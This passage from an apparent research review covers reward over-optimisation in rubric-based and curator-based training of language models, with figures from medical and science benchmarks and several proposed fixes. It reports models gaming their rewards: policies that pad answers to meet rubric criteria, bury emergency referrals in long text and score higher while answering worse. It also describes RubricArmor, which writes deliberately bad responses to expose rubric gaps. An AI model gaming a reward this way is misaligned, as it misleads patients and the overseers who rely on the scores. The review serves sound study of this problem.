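To test for omissions in the rubric itself, Mahmoud and colleagues had the three reference judges compare answers from the original model with answers from the medical policy trained with the strong verifier. The judges preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they didn't.

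The judges without the rubric also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities. The researchers repeated the test on HealthBench questions.

| Quality | RubricHub questions: original → trained | HealthBench questions: original → trained |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 → 5.63 | 4.60 → 5.44 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 → 4.00 | 4.78 → 4.36 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 → 2.80 | 5.42 → 4.04 |
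| Relevance | 5.91 → 4.82 | 5.82 → 5.56 |
| Safety | 5.76 → 5.61 | 5.11 → 5.14 |
| Overall | 4.91 → 3.89 | 4.64 → 4.41 |

Completeness was the only quality that clearly rose, most likely because the rubrics mainly reward responses for what they include. In a sample of the RubricHub rubrics, 90% of the weight went to criteria that reward a response for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading. Only 9% went to criteria that check for errors or unwanted content. During training, the share of "contains something" criteria that the policy met rose from 28% to 43%, while the share of other criteria it met fell from 52% to 50%. Answers grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters.

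Physicians' rubrics are less lopsided, with 23% of HealthBench's weight on errors and unwanted content. The conflict was also milder on HealthBench. Excluding ties, judges given the physicians' rubrics preferred the trained policy in 68% of comparisons, while judges without them preferred the original in 57%. But the policy was still trained on machine-written rubrics, so these results don't show whether training on the physicians' rubrics would have produced the same padding, though three-quarters of their weight also rewards adding things.

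The judges without a rubric also had a standard to follow. They were told to score factual correctness by the number of false claims, from none (7 points) to five or more (1 point). They were also told to score a long list with several errors below a shorter answer that is fully accurate. A longer answer will tend to lose points on this scale even if the same share of its claims is true. Among answers to the same question, those that met more of the "contains something" criteria had more false claims but not a higher error rate. The trained policy may therefore have been about as accurate per claim as the original. For a patient who acts on the answer, though, the number of false claims probably matters more than the proportion.

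### What a sum of criteria pays for

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports a larger drop and attributes it to a different part of the reward. The study trained Qwen3-4B on RubricHub's medical rubrics, using the weighted sum described in the previous section, and scored the policy on two sets of HealthBench criteria. Coverage is the score on the criteria physicians wrote for each question. Appropriateness is the score on the physicians' shared criteria, such as whether the response states an emergency referral clearly.

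Training raised the policy's coverage score, based on criteria physicians wrote for each question, from 26.6 to 32.1, but cut its appropriateness score, based on shared standards physicians also wrote, from 54.1 to 26.0. This is the most direct evidence here that adding up experts' criteria can mislead, although the experts' criteria were used only for testing.

When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", the trained policy replied with nearly 11,000 characters and failed both shared criteria for the case. One criterion was that the response not bury the referral in verbose text.

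This can happen because the reward is a sum, so gains on many minor criteria can outweigh a gain on an important one. Suppose a rubric has ten criteria of equal weight. One is for correctly deciding whether the patient needs emergency care, and the other nine are for minor advice, such as drinking fluids. If the policy makes the right decision half the time and mentions each piece of advice 20% of the time, its average reward is 0.05 + 0.18 = 0.23. Always making the right decision would raise the average to 0.28. Mentioning each piece of advice 90% of the time would raise it to 0.86, even if the decision were still wrong half the time. The advice is also easier to learn, because the policy can already mention fluids, whereas the decision takes clinical reasoning that it may lack.

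The researchers tested this incentive before any training by editing the original model's answers to 300 clinical cases. Naming a relevant item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points out of 100. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase raised it. An answer can therefore lose its main recommendation and still score higher if it also names a relevant item. Recommending a needless high-risk test did not lower the reward.

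The effect depended heavily on the subject. Appropriateness fell by 11 points in science and 7 in general dialogue, but rose by 16 in writing. When two judges compared writing samples without a rubric, they almost always preferred those from the trained policy. The paper doesn't establish why the effect varied by subject. Extra detail may improve a story or essay more easily than it improves medical advice, where the reader needs to find one decision quickly.

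### Making criteria hold together

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* proposes a fix called ProRubric. A language model sorts the criteria into two to five groups that follow the phases of a consultation, such as ruling out emergencies and deciding where the patient should go. It then rewrites each group as a short paragraph and adds a failure clause naming something that voids the whole group, such as delaying urgent care.

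The reward is still a weighted share, but it is calculated over groups of criteria instead of single criteria. Each group has the total weight of its criteria and counts only if the response meets all of them and doesn't trigger the failure clause. If the emergency decision is grouped with three pieces of advice, the advice adds nothing to the reward unless the decision is also right.

| Training method in medicine | Appropriateness | Coverage |
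|---|---|---|
| No training | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria, grouped but not reworded | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall mark for the list | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Shortening the answers barely helped, which suggests that length was not the main cause of the drop. Changing how the criteria were combined, without rewording them, did help. But ProRubric recovered only about 38% of the lost appropriateness, and having the verifier give one overall mark worked just as well in medicine. ProRubric's more elaborate design mattered more in science, where it recovered 7.5 points, compared with at most 3.2 for the simpler changes.

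ProRubric's policy still ends 17 points below the untrained model. The researchers describe this as a trade-off, because the untrained model gives cautious answers that miss most of the question-specific requirements. They also acknowledge that scores are still summed across groups, so extra material is still rewarded. ProRubric's answers averaged 9,800 characters, compared with 3,000 for the untrained model. In the editing test, naming an item without analysing it gained 2.2 points under ProRubric and deleting the key recommendation lost 2.2, so an answer with both changes would score about the same as the original.

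The paper presents its results as a correction to Mahmoud and colleagues, who had attributed the problem to important omissions from the rubrics. The two explanations are compatible. Changing only the aggregation reduced the loss, so summing must be part of the cause. But most of the loss remained, and no grouping can make a rubric penalise something that none of its criteria cover. ProRubric's failure clauses are new criteria that address such omissions, although removing them lowered appropriateness by only 2.3 points, which is within the variation between runs.

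The researchers also fine-tuned the model to imitate RubricHub's example responses, each the highest-scoring of six on its rubric. This raised appropriateness to 66.3, above the untrained model and much higher than training with any of the rewards did. Those responses may have come from a stronger model, and the fine-tuned policy did worse than the untrained one on two tests of medical and scientific knowledge. Still, the same kind of rubric seems to have worked for choosing among six ordinary responses but failed once training could tailor responses to it. Developers with expert rubrics might therefore get more from using them to select training examples than as a reward.

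The answers were graded by a model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Its balanced F1 against physicians' judgements was 0.62, compared with 0.65 for the average physician, so it is a reasonable substitute overall. It was furthest behind on criteria about complex responses, where it scored 0.45 against the physicians' 0.57. A second judge from another company ranked the training methods in nearly the same order. But the two judges disagreed when they compared ProRubric's medical answers with the untrained model's without a rubric. One preferred ProRubric's answers in about two-thirds of decided cases, while the other preferred the untrained model's in four-fifths.

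### Dropping criteria at random

Yang and colleagues still sum the scores on individual criteria, but they change which criteria count. Rubric Dropout ignores a random share of a prompt's criteria at each training step, usually 30% to 50%. It scores all responses to that prompt on the same remaining criteria, so their rewards stay comparable. The idea is that a template that satisfies "well organised" on every prompt will earn credit less reliably if that criterion is often missing, while a response that is good in many ways will score well whichever criteria remain.

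Near-duplicate criteria weaken the effect. If three criteria ask for the same thing and each is dropped independently 50% of the time, all three are dropped only 12.5% of the time. The researchers therefore also tried dropping similar criteria as a block, which removes the shared requirement 50% of the time.

These are the stronger judge's scores for the 8-billion-parameter policy:

| | Best score during training | Average over steps 400–600 |
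|---|---|---|
| Medicine, all criteria | 31.2 | 28.2 |
| Medicine, half dropped | 31.5 | 30.1 |
| Science, all criteria | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| Science, half dropped | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout hardly changed the best score and mainly slowed the decline afterwards. Even with half the criteria dropped, the science policy lost 16 points from its peak. Stopping ordinary training at its best point would have given a better policy than continuing with dropout. Developers need a trustworthy second score during training to know when to stop, and Yang and colleagues' stronger judge costs about twenty times as much per token as the verifier. Mahmoud and colleagues' probability gap might serve instead, and dropout is most useful to developers who have neither.

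The gain in medicine may also be due to chance. Almost every setting had a single training run, but the researchers trained the 4-billion-parameter medical policy twice with half the criteria dropped. The late averages were 26.2 and 23.1, compared with 23.2 without dropout, so only one run showed a gain. The comparison between block and ordinary dropout for this policy is also inconclusive, because block dropout was 1.1 points behind in the earlier pair of runs and 2.8 ahead in the later pair. The science gain at 8 billion parameters is larger and more convincing, but it rests on one run for each setting.

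### Attacking a rubric before training

Developers can also look for a rubric's gaps before a policy learns to exploit them. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, RubricArmor, that automates this search. One model writes a deliberately bad response that meets every criterion. A second model confirms that the flaw is real and serious. A third revises the rubric, and the system accepts the revision only if the bad response scores lower under it and a reviewing model finds the other criteria intact. This repeats for up to seven rounds.

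In one example, a user asks for the capital of France. The first rubric checks only that the response names Paris, so a response that also places Paris in Asia earns full marks. The repaired rubric adds a check for that mistake.

In tests on pairs of responses where one was known to be better, RubricArmor's rubrics identified the better response 77.1% of the time, compared with 74.0% for the best rival method and 70.1% for rubrics that the same model wrote in one attempt. Accuracy fell to 71.7% when the attacking model only described possible flaws instead of writing out the bad responses. The improvement didn't come from longer rubrics, because the average number of criteria on one of the benchmarks rose only from 4.36 to 4.66.

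They then trained three small models on 2,000 general chat requests. RubricArmor's rubrics gave the best result on 13 of 15 measures, including all those that correct for length or formatting, so longer answers probably don't explain their lead. Some margins were small, such as 65.2 against 64.4 on one benchmark. The researchers rightly call this indirect evidence that the method reduces exploitation, because they didn't track a reference score during training to see whether it peaked and fell.

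RubricArmor also requires each criterion to check only one thing. This should prevent the most common verifier mistake, giving partial credit for a compound criterion, but it makes the reward a sum of separately rewarded fragments, which ProRubric is designed to avoid. Developers could combine the two methods by checking criteria one at a time and giving credit only when a whole group passes, but verifier errors would then accumulate. If each check is right 92% of the time and errors are independent, a group of five criteria has about a one-in-three chance of at least one wrong mark.

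The attack can find only flaws that one model thinks of and another recognises. Fewer models will notice a subtly wrong drug dose than a claim that Paris is in Asia, and wrong doses were among the errors that HealthBench's rubrics caught least often. If the confirming model mistakes a correct but unusual treatment for a flaw, the repair will add a criterion that penalises good answers. A physician who confirmed the flaws instead could catch such mistakes, but would have to judge a new bad response for every prompt in every round.

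## Does collecting more selections keep the reward on target?

Experts can't judge every response a policy produces in training, but they can judge a sample at intervals, and developers can use those judgements to correct the proxy reward. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) measured how much expert judgement this takes. They used Claude Opus, a strong language model, in place of human experts to supervise two weaker models. The results therefore show whether a proxy can keep matching a better judge's judgements, but not whether those judgements match the intended reward.

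### Training in rounds

The method is a cycle:

1. Train the policy against the proxy reward.
2. Stop when the proxy's scores no longer bring better scores from the expert.
3. Have the expert criticise and score fresh responses from the current policy.
4. Update the proxy with this feedback and resume training.

Ye and Benton tried it on two tasks. Qwen3-8B wrote short stories of about 1,000 words, and Claude Haiku 4.5 planned experiments in AI alignment research. In each task, the proxy started from the same model as the policy, so it was much cheaper to run than the expert.

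For comparison, they also trained each policy directly on the expert's scores. This raised the average score, out of 100, by 39 points for stories and 18 for research plans. But it took on the order of 100,000 graded responses, far more than an editor could read. They judged every other method by how much of that gain it recovered:

share recovered = (score with the method − starting score) / (score with direct expert training − starting score)

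A method that raised the story score by 19.5 points would recover half the gain.

| Update to the proxy | Stories | Research plans |
|---|---|---|
| None, only the expert's grading instructions | 8% | 39% |
| New prompts containing a rubric | Up to 35%, with 50 times fewer expert samples | About 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Fine-tuning on less feedback | About 80%, with up to 20 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |
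| Fine-tuning on more feedback | 100%, with 3 times fewer | 100% |

Claude Opus wrote each rubric by comparing its own grading of ten responses with the proxy's and drafting instructions to close the gap. The researchers produced up to 20 rubrics this way and used the three that best matched the expert. Each rubric used only ten graded stories, but choosing among the rubrics took 800 more. Almost all the improvement in stories came in the first round. For research plans, the rubrics did no better than the expert's original instructions.

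Fine-tuning worked much better. The proxy learned to reproduce the expert's whole critique, including the score at the end. The version that used the fewest graded stories started with 3,000 and added 1,500 in each round. If a human editor needed ten minutes to read and criticise a story, the first batch would take 500 hours. Developers can't simply start with a small batch, because fine-tuning on a few examples made the story proxy agree with the expert less than before.

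### Do later rounds help?

The improvement could come from the amount of feedback, regardless of when the expert gave it. To test this, Ye and Benton saved the story proxy after each round and trained a new policy from the beginning against each version. The proxy trained only on the starting model's stories did not reproduce the full gain, but the proxies from the next two rounds did.

The later proxies had also learned from more stories. However, all the versions agreed with the expert about equally well on stories like the starting model's, and the later ones did better only after several hundred steps of training. This suggests it mattered which stories the expert had judged, not just how many. As the policy changes, it writes stories unlike any that the first proxy learned from.

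The case for repeated rounds is weaker for research plans, where further fine-tuning often did little to bring the proxy closer to the expert. The first batch of feedback may therefore have produced most of the recovery. Ye and Benton also ran each method only once or twice, and they note that runs with identical data varied considerably.

Repeated rounds also helped in an experiment with ordinary preference pairs. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds with small models, using a larger reward model in place of human labellers. Over-optimisation generally decreased from round to round, but most methods improved little after the third, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth. Training each new reward model on the pairs from all rounds so far worked much better than using only the latest pairs. Developers should therefore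 keep their curators' old selections, because these cover kinds of response that the current policy no longer produces.

They also need to decide whether to continue with the current policy or restart from the original. Wolf and colleagues found restarting more robust, because policies that over-optimised early often failed to recover. Ye and Benton mostly continued with the current policy, but also found over-optimisation hard to reverse. In their experiments with rubrics, they had the expert check 100 responses every 50 steps and stopped if the scores had clearly fallen.

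Measuring how well the proxy agrees with the expert is not a safe substitute for these checks. Agreement helped Ye and Benton choose between similar proxies, but the expert's scores sometimes fell while still positively correlated with the proxy's. An estimate based on each training step mostly predicted improvement, even while the expert's scores were falling. Ye and Benton suggest that sudden failures, such as incoherent or very long responses, may be responsible. In one run, the expert's score dropped sharply when the policy's stories quickly grew longer and switched languages.

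### Which feedback is worth collecting?

When Ye and Benton trained a story proxy on the expert's scores alone, the policy over-optimised against it within 200 steps in every round. The proxy had as much data as the most heavily fine-tuned version in the table. Fresh scores brought the proxy back into agreement with the expert each time, but only temporarily.

This result doesn't isolate the value of the expert's critiques, because the score-only proxy gave a number immediately while the others wrote a critique first, and writing may itself improve a judgement. A further experiment gives better evidence for the value of critiques. The proxy read each story with the expert's critique, but not the score, and wrote its own assessment. The researchers then trained it to produce the same assessment without seeing the critique. The policy recovered about 80% of the gain, as much as when the proxy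 also saw the scores.

Human curators could therefore perhaps explain what is wrong with a response instead of scoring it, which Ziegler's labelers found hard to do consistently. But Claude Opus wrote a detailed critique of every story, citing particular lines. An editor's note like "drags in the middle" gives a proxy much less to learn from, and nobody has shown that a proxy would benefit as much from such notes.

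Ye and Benton tested two ways of focusing the expert's time on responses that are difficult for the proxy, and neither did better than choosing responses at random. One method chose the responses on which the proxy's repeated scores varied most, and the other chose those on which its scores differed most from the expert's judgments. But the researchers picked only a handful of examples for a prompt from a pool of about 100 stories, and two prompts written from the same examples differed more than the selection methods did. Careful selection could still help when developers choose thousands of examples for fine-tuning.

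### Retraining on the picks themselves

Developers can also skip the reward model and train the next version of a model to imitate the responses that curators pick as the best of several. The medical model described earlier improved after one round of a similar process, in which it learned from the highest-scoring of six responses. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) covers what happens when the process repeats. Its main example is Midjourney, an image generator that offers four images for each request. The JourneyDB dataset contains the images that users chose to enlarge.

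Let p(x) be the probability that the current model produces response x, and r(x) the curator's reward for it. The model produces K candidates and the curator picks one, following the choice formula from earlier. Response x could be any of the K candidates and competes with K − 1 others, so its share of the picks is

p_next(x) = p(x) × average of [K e^r(x) / (e^r(x) + sum of e^r over the other K − 1 candidates)]

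The average covers all the sets of rivals that x might face. If K is large, the bottom of the fraction is close to K × M, where M is the average of e^r over everything the model produces. The two K's cancel, which leaves

p_next(x) = p(x) × e^r(x) / M

If the next model imitates the picks perfectly, each round therefore multiplies a response's probability by e^r(x), then divides by M so that the probabilities sum to one.

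Suppose a model writes half its stories in a plain style and half in an ornate one, and the editor gives plain stories a reward 0.2 higher. Offered one of each, the editor would take the plain story only 55% of the time. But with many candidates per pick, each round multiplies the odds of a plain story by e^0.2, or about 1.22. After 20 rounds the odds are e^4, or about 55 to one, so 98% of the stories are plain.

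| Rounds | Plain stories, two candidates per pick | Four candidates | Very many candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 62% | 68% | 73% |
| 10 | 73% | 82% | 88% |
| 20 | 88% | 95% | 98% |

Smaller choice sets slow the process, because the editor sometimes sees only ornate stories and has to pick one. But even when the editor chooses between just two stories, a 55% preference becomes an 88% share.

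Ferbach and colleagues also show that this process is closely related to training against a reward model. With many candidates, t rounds of picking and retraining give the same result as the best possible policy under a drift penalty of β = 1/t, so the β of 0.2 in the earlier road-toll example is equivalent to five rounds. Each extra round weakens the equivalent penalty, perhaps without developers realising it, whereas those who train against a reward model choose β in advance.

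### Losing variety

The average of e^r rises in each round, and it rises faster when the model's responses differ more in reward. The process therefore stops only when all the remaining responses have the same reward. Ferbach and colleagues prove that the model ends up producing only the highest-reward responses among those it could produce at the start, in their original proportions. Variety therefore survives only among the top responses, which the curator values exactly equally, and even responses that are almost as good disappear.

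They demonstrated this with a model that generates small images in ten categories, such as aeroplanes. In each round, the model produced 50,000 images and then learned from 2,500 that simulated curators had picked. When the reward was a classifier's estimate of the probability that an image showed an aeroplane, the model was producing almost only aeroplanes within ten rounds.

A second reward was the classifier's confidence about what an image showed, regardless of category. The classifier recognised some categories more easily than others, and over the rounds the model produced more images in some categories and fewer in others. An editor who tries to reward only clarity could have the same effect, because some subjects are easier to write about clearly.

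The formula gives the same result whether the editor picks for a good reason or on a whim, and the picks don't show which it was. If the plain stories really are better, 98% may be what the developers want, but if the editor just likes short sentences, the model has lost half its range for no benefit.

### Mixing in other data

The usual protection is to add reference data in every round, such as human writing or responses from the original model. If picks make up a share s of the training data, then

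p_next(x) = (1 − s) × share of x in the reference data + s × share of x among the picks

Suppose half the reference stories are plain, and the editor still slightly prefers plain stories and chooses among many candidates. If the editor's picks make up half the training data, the share of plain stories settles at about 55% instead of approaching 100%. If picks make up 90%, it settles at about 79%.

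Ferbach and colleagues prove that such a mixture still raises the average of e^r above its starting level. They also prove a limit on how far the model can move from the reference data, but only when picks make up less than 1/K of the training data, where K is the number of candidates (a quarter with four candidates). In their image experiment, picks made up about a third of the data. The categories stayed roughly balanced, and the average reward rose before levelling off.

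Reference data limits good preferences as much as bad ones. If plain stories really are better, the half-and-half mixture keeps nearly half the stories in the worse style. The model will also keep relearning any faults in the reference data.

*Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (2026) proposes alternating between curators with conflicting preferences. This works if their preferences are equal and opposite. An editor who favours plain stories by 0.2 multiplies their odds by 1.22, and one who favours ornate stories by 0.2 reverses this. But if the second editor's preference is only 0.1, the share of plain stories grows over every two rounds and reaches 73% after 20 rounds. *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (2025) also considers curators with different preferences, and relies on reference data to keep the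 process stable.

### When curators' tastes change

So far the editor's taste has stayed the same for 20 rounds, but people who read a lot of a model's writing may come to like it more. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) adds this to the theory by assuming that the curators' preferences move part of the way towards the average features of the model's latest output after each round. It cites evidence that people's opinions on a subject shift after they use a biased AI writing assistant.

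With fixed preferences, the model at least ends up with the responses that the curators liked best at the start. But if curators learn to like what they see most often, the model can settle on any response that gains enough of an early lead. Their approval at the end would then be poor evidence that the model had improved.

Wei and colleagues prove that a response takes over when it already has more than three-quarters of the probability and the curators' preferences are already close to it. This is narrower than their description of the result, which says even a slight advantage is enough. They also prove that enough reference data leads to a single stable outcome, wherever the model and the curators start.

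It isn't clear how far this applies to professionals. An editor with 20 years' experience may be harder to influence than an ordinary user, but an editor who reads machine-written drafts all day also sees far more of them. The familiar responses suggested earlier for detecting drift would show whether an editor's choices were changing.

### Models that learn from each other's picks

A model's curated output can also end up in another model's training data. Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *When and How Human Curation Backfires*, give the example of news organisations with different political leanings. Editors at each one might choose AI-written drafts that suit their readers. If those drafts later help train the other organisation's model, each model also learns from the other organisation's preferences.

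The researchers simulated such a conflict with two image generators, one whose curators preferred warm colours and one whose curators preferred cool ones. At first, each model's training data was half curators' picks and half real images. The researchers then added 2,000 picks to the warm model's 8,000 training images, which raised the share of picks from 50% to 60%.

Collecting more selections made the warm model's images warmer when no more than 30% of its synthetic data came from the cool model. With a larger share from the cool model, the same increase made the images less warm, because many of the added selections came from a model with the opposite preference.

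Adding picks also reduced the share of real images from 50% to 40%, but the same reduction occurred in the cases where curation helped, so it can't explain the reversal on its own. However, the preferences were artificial and extreme, and sometimes produced images of almost a single colour. Zhang and colleagues describe the experiments as stress tests that show a reversal is possible but don't measure how often it happens.

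They also argue that more curation can backfire even when the added picks favour the right quality. Their example pairs a model that writes captions with one that generates images from them. With the numbers in that example, though, retraining would never settle at the outcome they calculate, because any small departure from it would grow by about 64% with each full exchange between the models.

A simpler example shows that their point can hold in a stable system. Suppose curators care only about clarity, and their picks make captions one unit clearer but one unit less detailed. Less detailed captions lead to vaguer images, which make the next captions 1.5 units less clear. The captions end up half a unit less clear than before, even though every pick favoured clarity.

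Testing a model only on its original task can miss such changes. In another of the experiments, one small language model summarised long articles and another paraphrased short texts, and each was trained only on data from the other. Their scores on their own tasks hardly changed, but they behaved differently on the other task's texts.

Malicious curators can also stop a model from learning what its users really prefer. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, Wei and Zhang (2025) find that adding real data is not enough on its own to defend against this.

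### What fresh selections can't correct

When a policy starts producing a kind of response that the proxy overrates, the expert can mark it down, and training the proxy on these new selections can make it match the expert's judgment again. This worked over several rounds in Ye and Benton's story experiments, though the expert there was a language model.

Collecting more selections can't correct a difference between the expert's preferences and the intended reward. If an editor favours plain stories by 0.2 for no good reason, the reward model will only learn that preference more precisely from 100,000 more picks. It will match the editor's choices almost perfectly, and the policy trained on it will still stop writing ornate stories.

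Ye and Benton ran into a version of this problem when they trained directly on the expert's scores. There was no proxy to exploit, but prolonged training still led to mode collapse, in which a model's responses become very similar. The expert scored each response separately, so a good story earned the same high score no matter how many others like it the model had written. The researchers had to decide for themselves when to stop training.

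Curators may be able to correct this kind of fault if developers show them several responses at once. An editor who mildly likes stories that open with the weather may object when 30 in a row do. The theory of retraining on picks excludes this possibility by assuming that a response's reward doesn't depend on how common it has become. Developers could therefore ask curators to judge batches of responses to different prompts, as well as single responses.

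Seeing more responses won't correct a curator's factual mistake. A clinician who learned an outdated dose will still approve it in the twentieth round, and by then the policy will recommend it more often. Correcting the clinician's approvals requires evidence from outside the selections, such as current guidelines or patient outcomes.
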